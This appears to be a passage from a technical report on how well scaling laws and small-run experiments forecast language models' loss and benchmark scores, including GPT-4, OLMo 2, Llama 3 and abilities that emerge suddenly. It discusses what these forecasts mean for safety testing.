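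Another warning sign was how precise Hoffmann and colleagues claimed their results were. They put one exponent in their advice between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that a range this narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. The range should have been about 50 times wider. Anyone who receives a loss forecast from a developer should ask what its margin of error is and how the developer calculated it.

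### How far the curve can reach

A formula can fit existing runs well and still predict new ones badly. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted Hoffmann's formula to all the runs in one part of DeepMind's data, and the formula matched even the largest. The paper then fitted it to only the lower-compute runs and tried to predict the higher-compute ones, the largest of which used 50 times as much compute as any run in the fit. The formula was noticeably less accurate on these predictions, and its errors grew as the gap in compute widened.

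Hoffmann and colleagues fitted separate lines to the smallest, middle and largest thirds of their best runs, and the lines had different slopes. The true relationship bends slightly, so a forecast based on very small models differs from one based on moderately small models. DeepMind had only two comparable runs at full scale, Gopher and Chinchilla, which provide very little evidence about the bend.

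Small models are also hard to train well. A training run has many settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the parameters. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted a scaling law to models with between 4 million and 34 million parameters and tested it on a model with 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings for each size, no law was visible. With 64 combinations, the law appeared but extrapolated poorly. It was accurate only with 256.

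Good settings are rarer in small models than in large ones. Among models with 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations came close to the best achievable loss. With 134 million parameters, the share was 28.1%. A developer that doesn't search hard enough therefore makes its small models look worse than they should, and the curve comes out too steep. The search takes little compute, since the smallest of these models trains in under an hour on a single chip. Lourie and colleagues caution that even after this tuning, extrapolation compounds small errors.

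### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published in March 2023, describes the best-known success, a prediction of GPT-4's final loss on internal company code that was not in the training data. OpenAI used a simpler formula than Hoffmann's, with compute (C) as the only input: L(C) = aC^b + c. The constant c is the unavoidable loss, and b is negative, so the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows.

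The trial models were trained with the same method as GPT-4 but used at most one ten-thousandth of its compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run began, without using any of its partial results, and reported that the curve predicted the final loss with high accuracy. This gap in compute, at least 10,000-fold, is far larger than the 50-fold gap that caused trouble for Hoffmann's formula. It probably helped that OpenAI had to estimate three constants instead of five and could tune every model on the curve for the forecast.

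OpenAI also predicted how well GPT-4 would write code, using HumanEval, a set of short programming problems with automatic tests. The pass rate for each problem is the share of the model's attempts that pass the tests. OpenAI averaged the negative logarithm of the pass rate over the problems and found that this average fell as a power law in compute. It based its predictions on models trained with at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and recorded them before GPT-4's training ended.

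For its coding forecast, OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, based on how smaller models had done. The report shows an accurate prediction for the third-easiest group, which had 23 problems. The predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. Small models almost never solve the hardest problems, which are the ones a safety tester would most want to know about, so there is hardly any trend to extend.

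The report includes one example of a trend that reversed. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model must judge whether someone was right to take a bet, given the odds and the result. The correct answer depends on the odds, but a careless reader may go by whether the person won. OpenAI's earlier models had done worse as they got larger, and extending that trend would have predicted a very poor score for GPT-4, which got nearly every question right.

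These forecasts are good evidence that a developer can predict loss, but outsiders cannot repeat them because OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, compute or training data. OpenAI could also choose which predictions to publish, and a company would have little reason to publish one that missed badly.

### The break of 2026

More than three years later, OpenAI published a much longer record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gives the losses of its base models, meaning models after pretraining and before any post-training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most methods in modern AI only make use of an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. The record supports OpenAI's proposal for shared limits, which Pachocki considers urgent enough to outweigh the disadvantage of showing competitors where the company stands.

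The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out text from OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed it for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines, leaving out OpenAI's newest internal model, and found a sharp break in February 2026. Before that, loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since then it has fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

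At the old pace, each year's models assigned the correct next token about 2% more probability than the previous year's, as a geometric average over the text. At the new pace, the yearly gain is about 17%. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI's base models had changed little between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3 and was very large by GPT-6.2.

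A steady rise in compute can't explain this. Under a scaling law, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before, so progress with an unchanged recipe should slow down. Unless the measurement is wrong, OpenAI must have increased compute much faster than before, improved its recipe, or both.

The measurement has weaknesses. OpenAI admits that the set of held-out text is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact, although Don't Worry About the Vase doubts it. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer packs the same code into 4% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the code equally well will have a loss of 0.52 per token instead of 0.50. That increase would hide about a year of progress at the old pace. If uncorrected, such a change would make the years before 2026 look too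 flat and exaggerate the break, but it could hardly produce the steep fall since February.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a fairly mundane explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. It then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research, along with computing power it had not been able to use. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, in similar terms. gw does not claim that this is certainly right, only that other explanations have to beat it.

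If gw is right, the fast decline is partly catch-up and should slow once the backlog is gone. The average since 2022, a little under 0.05 a year, might then predict the next few years better than either of METR's lines. But *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks a similar burst of advances in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. In that case, even the steep line could be too shallow.

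OpenAI could help settle the question by publishing each model's training compute. Its chart shows loss against date, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. If the recent models lie on the old curve but much further along it, their loss fell because of more compute, whereas if they lie below the curve, the training recipe improved.

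### Forecasts from an old recipe

The break shows a limit of all such forecasts. The constants in a scaling law apply to one training recipe, and a better recipe has different constants. A forecaster who uses the old constants will predict too high a loss and underestimate the new model.

An outsider who extended OpenAI's earlier trend in February 2026 would have forecast a fall of about 0.017 by November. On METR's fitted line, the actual fall was about 0.117, which would have taken more than five years at the old pace. Someone planning safeguards from that forecast would have expected to have until 2031 to prepare for a fall that large.

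A developer is in a much better position, because it can train new small models with the new recipe and fit a new curve. Before OpenAI began its large runs of 2026, such trials could have shown that a much lower loss was coming. Governments and independent evaluators can't do this without the recipe. For them, current results from small runs would be more useful than a long history of published models. The European Commission could reasonably ask a company whether the small models behind its forecast used the same recipe as the planned model.

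Even the developer has to repeat the exercise whenever it changes something important, such as the mix of training text. It also has to trust that an improvement seen in small models will carry over to large ones. If a new method helps only above a certain size, the developer won't see the benefit in runs below that size.

### What a loss forecast leaves out

Very different changes in a model can produce the same fall in average loss. A fall of 0.022 could mean that the probability of every correct token rose by a factor of about 1.02. It could also mean that the probability of the correct token rose from 10% to 90% on 1% of tokens and stayed the same on the rest. If those tokens are the crucial steps in writing a working cyberattack, the second change matters far more to a safety tester, but a forecast of average loss would be the same for both. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) show in *Neural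 Neural Scaling Laws* that using the losses of individual tokens, not only their average, improves predictions of task performance. Some task scores rise steadily as average loss falls, while others level off or get worse.

Loss also doesn't reflect anything that happens after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica reports that they scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) makes the same point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, released the company's loss curve in response to OpenAI's. He calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it to set a limit on development.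 One drawback, Lorica reports, is that companies would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning instead.

Loss can also improve faster than measured capability. OpenAI's loss broke from its trend in 2026 while two broad indices of capability stayed on theirs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on a METR research note. METR tentatively suggests that this happened because models differ in how well they use additional output, for example to reason at greater length.

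Loss is a better guide to capabilities when models share the same pretraining data. Lourie and colleagues cite research from 2025 which found that such models have the same capabilities if they have the same loss, even if they differ in size or design. A developer could therefore match a planned model's predicted loss to that of an existing model trained on the same data. But developers of frontier models usually aim for a loss that no earlier model has reached, so they have no existing model to use for comparison. When OpenAI published its chart, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

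## Predicting task scores from smaller runs

Most methods for forecasting benchmark scores first predict the loss, then convert it into a score. Others skip the loss, sort the questions by difficulty first, or learn from records of past training runs. On familiar tests, the better forecasts come within two or three points of the actual score, but some miss by ten. None of the main studies tried to forecast a dangerous capability.

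### The two-step method

The first step fits the same kind of formula to small models as an ordinary loss forecast does, but it predicts the loss on a benchmark's correct answers instead of on general text. The tester gives a small model a question and its correct answer, and records the probability the model assigns to the answer. The *task loss* is the negative logarithm of that probability, divided by the answer's length in bytes. Counting bytes instead of tokens makes it easier to compare models with different tokenizers.

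The second step predicts accuracy from task loss. Weak models have a high task loss and score no better than chance. As the loss falls, accuracy climbs steeply and then levels off once models get nearly everything right, so the forecaster fits an S-shaped curve to the small models' scores.

Some invented numbers show how the steps combine. A developer plans a model with 10 billion parameters (N) and 1 trillion training tokens (D), and wants to know its score on a test with four options per question. The small runs have given

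task loss = 0.50 + 15/N^0.2 + 150/D^0.25 = 0.50 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.80

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75/(1 + e^(10 × (task loss − 0.80))).

The forecast is 62.5%. If the first curve were slightly off and the finished model's task loss were 0.76, its accuracy would be 69.9%. A 5% error in the loss would therefore produce an 11% error in the score.

The same mistake would barely change the predicted scores of the small models. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens would have a task loss of 1.14 and score 27.5%, barely above chance. The S-curve is nearly flat there, so lowering the loss by 0.04 would add only about one percentage point. A forecaster can therefore fit the small models well and still make large errors where the score rises fastest.

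### Llama 3 and the model ladder

Meta used the two-step method to forecast the scores of its largest Llama 3 model. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company first fitted a straight line relating training compute to the loss on correct answers, then an S-curve relating that loss to accuracy. For the second fit, Meta added models from its previous generation, Llama 2, some of which had used more compute than the small trial runs. The paper describes the method as accurate but gives only one example, a set of school science questions called ARC-Challenge, which isn't enough to show how well the method works on other benchmarks.

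In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried this on eight tasks. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, using four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and four amounts of training text for each size. They then predicted the scores of two larger models from OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. One had 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 4 trillion tokens, and the other had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 5 trillion.

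The whole ladder took 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 3.2% of the compute for the 7B target and 1.3% of the compute for the 13B target. The researchers say earlier forecasts, including Llama 3's, used at least 5%. The 7B target used about 80 times as much compute as the largest single run on the ladder, and the 13B target used about 200 times as much.

| Benchmark | Subject | 7B: forecast | 7B: actual | 13B: forecast | 13B: actual |
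|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Academic and professional exams | 48.4 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 51.6 |
| HellaSwag | Continuing everyday scenes | 82.5 | 81.3 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| PIQA | Physical common sense | 81.2 | 82.0 | 82.1 | 83.0 |
| Social IQa | Social situations | 58.7 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | General common sense | 75.7 | 72.6 | 77.6 | 74.1 |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 44.2 | 49.4 | 44.9 | 48.6 |
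| ARC-Easy | Easier school science | 76.6 | 84.6 | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 51.5 | 61.9 | 52.7 | 63.8 |

The forecasts were within about 2 points on the first four benchmarks. On the other four, they missed by 6.9 points on average. These misses were mostly underestimates, which are worse than overestimates for someone watching for danger.

On ARC-Challenge, the errors from the two steps added up. The first step put the 7B model's task loss 7% too high. Even with the true loss, the S-curve would have predicted a score of about 57%, when the actual score was 61.9%. Together the two errors lowered the forecast to 51.5%. On Social IQa, the first step also overestimated the loss, by 4.3%, but by luck the S-curve erred in the opposite direction, and the forecast was only 1.2 points too low.

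Forecasters can get some warning that a prediction will be far off. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much task loss fluctuated between the last ten checkpoints of their largest ladder model. Benchmarks with larger fluctuations tended to have larger errors in the second step, with a correlation of 0.82 across ten benchmarks. (Two of the ten, BoolQ and Winogrande, are not in the table because the ladder models' scores on them did not rise steadily.) Reducing the ladder's total compute to 0.1% of the 7B target's raised the error on MMLU from 1.3% of the score to about 12%.

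These results are a weaker test than a forecast recorded in advance, such as OpenAI's for GPT-4's coding score. The researchers chose among several versions of their method after seeing how well each predicted the two targets, which a developer can't do when the target doesn't exist yet. They picked the version that did best on MMLU, the benchmark they cared about most. A version that used loss on ordinary web text in place of task loss would have cut the 7B error on ARC-Challenge from 16.9% to 1.4%, but increased the error on MMLU.

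The forecasts also depend on the question format. Bhagia and colleagues scored each model by which answer text it found most probable, a format in which even small models show progress. In the more usual format, where the model sees all the options and picks a letter, every ladder model scored at chance. The 7B target did too until about 70,000 steps into its training, when its accuracy rose sharply on all the tasks at once. For the 13B target, this happened at about 20,000 steps. The researchers could fit a curve for this format only by using checkpoints of the targets themselves from after the jump, so a developer could not have used the ladder models to predict when it would happen.

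### Predicting the score directly

If errors build up between the two steps, an obvious remedy is to use only one. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted accuracy straight to compute. The Apple team trained 130 models, the largest with 17 billion parameters, and tested them on 12 benchmarks in general knowledge, mathematics and coding. Their formula is

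−log Q = A/C^α,

where Q is accuracy after a correction for guessing, C is compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark.

A model that scores 55% on a four-option test has a corrected accuracy of 40%, because its score is 30 points above chance and a perfect score is 75 points above chance. The negative natural logarithm of 0.40 is 0.92. If α is 0.2, ten times the compute reduces this to 0.58, which corresponds to a corrected accuracy of 56% and a raw score of 67%.

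The team fitted the constants to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted scores for runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.0 points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In a comparison of methods, the direct formula had an average error of 1.5 points (the paper doesn't explain why this differs from the 2.0), while two-step methods averaged 4.4 to 4.7. The two-step method with an S-curve usually fit the smaller runs well but predicted the larger ones badly.

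Bhagia and colleagues had found almost the opposite. Their one-step version did worse than the two-step method on half the benchmarks for the 7B target. But their version had seven constants to estimate from 16 runs, whereas the Apple formula has two. The Apple team also predicted across a much smaller gap, so its result doesn't show which method would do better across a 200-fold gap.

The larger Apple runs were already finished when the team did this work. The team excluded them from the fit, but chose the formula's form after exploring the data. It also excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, because those scores were too noisy. The formula is therefore of little use for predicting an ability that small models lack.

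Krajewski and colleagues extended the formula to predict the chance that a model writes at least one correct program in *k* attempts. This would be useful to safety testers because someone who attacks a computer system may need only one success in many attempts. The researchers found that this chance also follows a regular pattern, and that extra attempts help a more heavily trained model more. They fitted the pattern on HumanEval, the set of short programming problems that OpenAI used for GPT-4, with smaller models and up to 32 attempts. On held-out cases with more compute or more attempts, the average error was 2.8 points.

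### Sorting questions by difficulty

A single curve can also mispredict a benchmark score when the benchmark mixes easy and hard questions. Suppose a model solves one question 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Its expected score is 50%. A forecaster who averages the negative logarithms of the two success rates and converts back gets 30%, their geometric mean. If the model solved both questions half the time, both methods would give 50%. Formulas that convert average loss to average score are therefore safest when the questions are about equally hard.

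Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, used this to forecast the scores of a 70-billion-parameter model at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. They trained smaller models with up to 12 billion parameters and had each attempt every question many times, for example 100, to measure how often it solved that question. A computer program grouped questions with similar solve rates across the models, and the researchers fitted a separate curve to each group. They dropped the groups with no usable trend, predicted the large model's score on the rest, and converted that into a score for the whole benchmark.

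The target model used about 27 times as much compute as the largest of the smaller models. Across eight benchmarks, including mathematics, coding and reading, the predictions were off by 1.63 points on average and 2.4 at most. The paper's abstract gives the average as 1.36, but its detailed results average 1.63. Fitting a single curve to each whole benchmark gave an average error of 3.1 points, and predicting scores by way of general training loss gave 5.3.

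Much of that accuracy came from the last conversion, for which the team used finished models of other kinds. One was Qwen2-72B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba that is about as large as the target. Its scores on the predictable questions and the full benchmark gave the researchers a point on the conversion curve near the target model's position. Without such a model, the average error rose to 4.0 points and the largest to 8.8. A company building the strongest model so far may not have a comparable one to use.

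The questions left out are also a problem. On BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, only about half of the questions were in groups with a usable trend. The conversion step assumes that scores on the other half will track scores on these questions as they did for earlier models. That assumption worked for BBH but is riskier for a hacking test, where the hardest problems matter most. Another gap, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge, is that their theory assumes the model answers immediately, whereas today's frontier models usually reason first.

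### Forecasts from the start of a run

Once a training run has begun, its early results are better evidence of its later scores than results from any smaller model. Hu and colleagues trained a neural network on the records of 144 pretraining runs. The models in those runs had 90 million to 1 billion parameters, were trained on 24 datasets, and were each tested repeatedly on 66 tasks. Given the first 20% of a new run, the network forecast the scores for the remaining 80%.

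The network's average error was 1.99 points, against 3.56 for a standard S-curve that maps average loss to accuracy, even though the researchers gave the S-curve the run's true future loss, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. The network also did better than the S-curve on models of up to 12 billion parameters and on 13 tasks it hadn't been trained on.

About 90% of the improvement came from giving a flexible program the scores so far, and only about 10% from the losses on individual tokens. The network also gives a range with each forecast. Its 80% ranges contained the true score 77.6% of the time, so they were only slightly too narrow. None of the other score forecasts described so far came with a range that had passed such a check.

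This fits better with tests of checkpoints, where it could help set a safety buffer, because it is not a forecast made before training. It would probably help least with an ability that stays at chance level for the first fifth of the run, because those early scores would contain almost no information.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, looked for a signal that appears before a model can solve the task. They show the model an expert's written solution and measure how well it predicts each token. A model that could never find a proof by itself may still assign a high probability to the crucial line, given the lines before it. The test takes little compute because the model doesn't have to write anything.

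The researchers built 80 *proxy measures* by combining ten measures of agreement with the expert, such as whether the expert's token was among the model's top five, with eight ways of deciding which tokens count most. In one test, they chose a combination of these measures using other benchmarks and a sample of 18 finished models, then used it to rank all 18 on hard reasoning benchmarks. The ranking had a correlation of 0.81 with the true order, where 1 would be a perfect match. Ranking the same models by their loss on ordinary web text gave a correlation of 0.36.

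The paper also forecasts the final scores of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, from checkpoints in the first 6% of its pretraining, an 18-fold extrapolation. Across ten benchmarks, forecasts from the proxy measures missed by 2.4 points on average, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute. But on ARC-Easy the proxy forecast missed by 4.9 points and the loss forecast by only 0.1, and on OpenBookQA the proxy forecast missed by 6.9 points while the compute forecast was almost exactly right. The paper is therefore too generous in describing the proxies as comparable even where another method did better.

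All the extrapolation tests used one model family at one size, and the best proxy measure differed from task to task. If the idea carried over to dangerous capabilities, a tester could look for progress on a long cyberattack before any checkpoint could complete one. But Patel and colleagues haven't tested it on tasks where a model works as an agent. A written solution is also a poor match for a cyberattack, where each step depends on how the attacked system responds. The tester would also need a collection of expert attack plans, which is dangerous to keep.

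The table compares how far each method extrapolated and how much the researchers could know about the target. None of the benchmarks measured a dangerous capability, so the last column gives the nearest thing to one.

| Method | Extrapolation in compute | What was known of the target | Nearest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step, Llama 3 | Small runs and older models, at least 5% of target's compute | Forecast published with the finished model | School science |
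| Two-step, model ladder | About 80 and 200 times the largest small run | Finished; used to compare versions of the method | Academic exams |
| Direct fit | Up to 6.7 times | Finished; kept out of the fit | Short programs |
| Difficulty groups | About 27 times | Finished; used to compare versions of the method | Short programs |
| Neural network | 5 times, within a run | First 20% of the run | Academic exams |
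| Proxy measures | 18 times, within a run | First 6% of the run | Academic exams |

The ranking of 18 models by Patel and colleagues included tests of competitive programming and graduate-level science, but it compared finished models and did not extrapolate. Even these tests differ greatly from a task in which an agent spends hours breaking into a network.

### When the training data changes

All of these methods except the neural network assume that the planned model will learn from the same kind of text as the models behind the forecast. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, showed why this matters. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints and compared each one's loss on general text with its loss on the correct answers of benchmark questions. For models with the same training setup, the points fell along one curve:

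task loss ≈ K × (general loss − E₁)^κ + E₂.

E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses such a model could reach on the two kinds of text, and K and κ set the shape of the curve.

The researchers then changed one part of the setup at a time. Replacing the usual transformer design with Mamba, which processes text in a very different way, barely moved the curve. Changes to model size, context length and training settings made little or no difference, and the tokenizer usually had only a minor effect. Changing the pretraining text, however, shifted the curve a lot, and even removing duplicate passages from one dataset shifted it slightly.

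Lourie and colleagues base on this research their claim that models with equal loss have equal abilities as long as the pretraining data stays the same. They also tested the claim on a few tasks easy enough for very small models, including ARC-Easy. Models with two different arrangements of layers followed the same trend.

However, the evidence is better for losses than for scores. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured how probable the correct answers were, not how often a model chose them. One of their Mamba models never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, although its task loss followed the curve well. Xu and colleagues at ByteDance did measure accuracy, and they found exceptions. At the same training loss, smaller models could outscore larger ones on a Chinese exam benchmark, perhaps because a small model has to train for longer to reach that loss. The learning-rate schedule also affected maths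 scores. It is therefore reasonable to guess at first that models with equal loss on the same data are equally able, but their scores may differ by several points.

Even the first guess fails when the training data changes. If a developer adds a collection of software exploits to its next training mix, the model could become far better at hacking than an older model with the same average loss. The Apple team saw a large effect from training data when it trained a second series of models only on C4, a collection of ordinary web pages. The formula still described scores on eight general benchmarks well, but scores in code and mathematics stayed at chance.

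As with a loss forecast, the developer then has to train new small models on the new mix. Task loss can fall smoothly while accuracy is still at chance, so the first of the two steps can work even with weak models. The second step still needs models good enough to score above chance, and the only such models may be from an older generation trained on different data. Meta, for example, fitted Llama 3's S-curve using Llama 2 models, which had a different data mix and tokenizer. It assumed that a given loss on the correct answers would mean the same accuracy in both generations. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not test that link between loss and accuracy.

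Small runs are better at comparing datasets than at predicting a score. Patel and colleagues used proxy measures on tiny models, some with only 4 million parameters, to rank 25 collections of pretraining text. The tiny models put more than 85% of the pairs of collections in the same order as 1-billion-parameter models trained on the same text, with about one ten-thousandth of the compute that ranking by benchmark scores would have needed. A developer can use such a ranking to choose the collection that will probably produce the better model, but it doesn't show whether either model will cross a threshold, which a safety team needs to know.

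Training data often changes within a single run as well. Many developers finish pretraining with a short phase of selected, higher-quality text, which can raise scores quickly. Bhagia and colleagues tested their forecasts on OLMo 2 models from before that phase, and Xu and colleagues say their method does not account for it. Either kind of forecast would probably be too low for the fully pretrained model, unless the small models had gone through the same final phase.

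## Abilities that appear suddenly or get worse with scale

To forecast a benchmark score, a developer needs small models that do at least slightly better than chance. On some tasks, every small model fails but a larger one succeeds. On others, scores fall as models grow and may later recover. Dangerous capabilities often depend on long, difficult tasks, where small models are especially likely to score zero.

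### The dispute over emergence

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and collected dozens of examples. On short arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored near zero until about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute and then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10²³ FLOP. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less scored no better than random guessing.

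Experts can misread a flat trend. In a task called Word in Context, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that its design or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with much the same design and about eight times as much training compute.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose a model gets credit only if every part of its answer is right. If it gets each part right with probability *p*, and mistakes are independent, its chance of getting all *n* parts right is *pⁿ*. For a ten-part answer, raising *p* from 80% to 95% raises that chance from 11% to 60%.

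| Success per step | Ten-step task | Fifty-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | Practically 0% |
| 80% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |

A steady improvement in a model's success rate per step can look like a sudden ability when a test only gives credit for problems with every step right. On such a test with 100 ten-step problems, a model with 50% success per step would probably score zero.

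Schaeffer and colleagues examined an apparent jump in GPT-3's ability to add four-digit numbers. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jump became a smooth improvement. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed cases of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, involved just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. By choosing a harsh enough rule, they made image-processing networks seem to gain abilities suddenly too.

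Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six of their tasks, they found that small models assigned more probability to the right answers as model size increased, even while their scores stayed near chance. But they could not predict from this at what size the scores would rise, and it is much easier to find a smooth measure after the jump than to pick the right one beforehand.

The formula is also only approximate, because mistakes are rarely independent. An agent may notice an error and repair it, or misunderstand the task at the start and get everything wrong. A forecaster who multiplies the success rates of the steps could get an estimate that is much too high or much too low.

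For many dangers, the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters, because an attacker who completes nine of ten steps has usually not broken in. The jump in successful attacks would be real even if the underlying skill grew smoothly. The "mirage" argument is a reason to measure each step as well as the whole task.

### Jumps that smoother scores do not remove

Some abilities still appear suddenly when researchers change the scoring method. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models on the same mix of English and Chinese text and compared their scores on twelve benchmarks with their pretraining loss. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, which consisted of exam questions and school maths problems in the two languages, models of every size stayed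 at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2.

The researchers then rescored the two exam benchmarks with continuous measures, including the probability that a model assigned to the right option. This probability also stayed flat until about the same loss and then rose. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found the same kind of jump in probabilities on MMLU and CommonsenseQA.

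Part of this may come from the question format. The small models in Bhagia and colleagues' study, for example, beat chance only when they did not have to pick a letter. A model may have the knowledge for an exam before it learns to connect each answer with its letter. In that case, even the probability it gives the right letter would jump once it learned the connection.

A threshold in loss would help forecasters because loss is fairly predictable. But the 2.2 threshold applies only to this text and tokenizer, and Du and colleagues could find it only because some of their models had already passed it. Thresholds in compute are even less stable. LLaMA-13B outscored GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute, which Du and colleagues attribute to more training text and better filtering.

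Luck also affects when an ability appears. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of small open models. Runs of the same size differed in their random starting values. Some of the smaller models never learned a simple task of repeating a sequence, and the others learned it at widely different times. All the models with 160 million or 410 million parameters learned it, usually earlier than the smaller ones.

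In each case the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. The researchers traced this to attention, the part of the network that selects which earlier tokens to use. When they copied the attention patterns of 16 components from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, the earlier one gained most of the ability. This is good evidence that the jump reflects a real change inside the model rather than the choice of scoring rule. However, these are tiny models and single test items, and an average over thousands of varied questions would probably rise more gradually.

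Chance can also create a jump in a chart that compares models of different sizes. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes many small models trained to add numbers and tested on longer problems than those they were trained on. At many sizes, the models split into one group that did well and another that did badly. A researcher who trains only one model per size, as frontier developers usually do at full size, could see a smooth trend or a sudden breakthrough, depending on which group each model happened to fall into.

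### How often the trend is smooth

Well-known examples of emergence don't show how common the problem is. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) plotted scores against loss for 46 tasks from an earlier study. They counted a task as predictable if the points fell close to a straight line after a simple transformation, such as taking the exponential of the loss. Only 18 tasks (39%) met this standard.

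They sorted the other 28 into five classes. *Inverse* scores get worse as loss falls. *Nonmonotonic* scores change direction. *Noisy* scores improve but scatter so widely that the line is of little use. *Trendless* scores show no clear relationship with loss, and *breakthrough* scores stay flat before rising steeply.

The 39% figure somewhat understates how much forecasters can predict, because an S-curve can fit a breakthrough task if some of the models used in the fit have already started to improve on it. The figure also comes from a single set of models. But the tasks include popular benchmarks, so a developer can't assume that scores on a new test will change predictably with scale.

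The trend can also change with details that seem unimportant, such as the text used to measure loss. Models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, followed the same line on the benchmark HellaSwag when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured the same models' loss on computer code, the C4 models seemed much better at any given loss, although no model's score had changed. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the same switch reversed which collection looked better.

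The researchers also compared two studies that had ten tasks in common. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in one study but followed a clean trend in the other, which used different prompts and a different number of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, appeared to have no trend in one study only because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses. A developer that reports a smooth trend should therefore show that the trend holds under the same test and setup it will use on the finished model.

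### Scores that fall and then recover

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes eleven datasets from the contest. One of them is Hindsight Neglect, the betting task on which GPT-4 reversed a declining trend.

Many of these trends did not last. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested models trained with five times as much compute as any in the contest, and performance still got steadily worse on only four of the eleven tasks. They suggest that such tasks contain an easier, misleading task. In Hindsight Neglect, the misleading task is to judge a bet by whether it won. Small models can do neither task and guess, medium models do the misleading task, and large models do the correct task.

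If a dangerous capability followed this pattern, scores would fall through the whole series of trial models, and the forecast would mislead the developer into expecting the planned model to be safer than the last.

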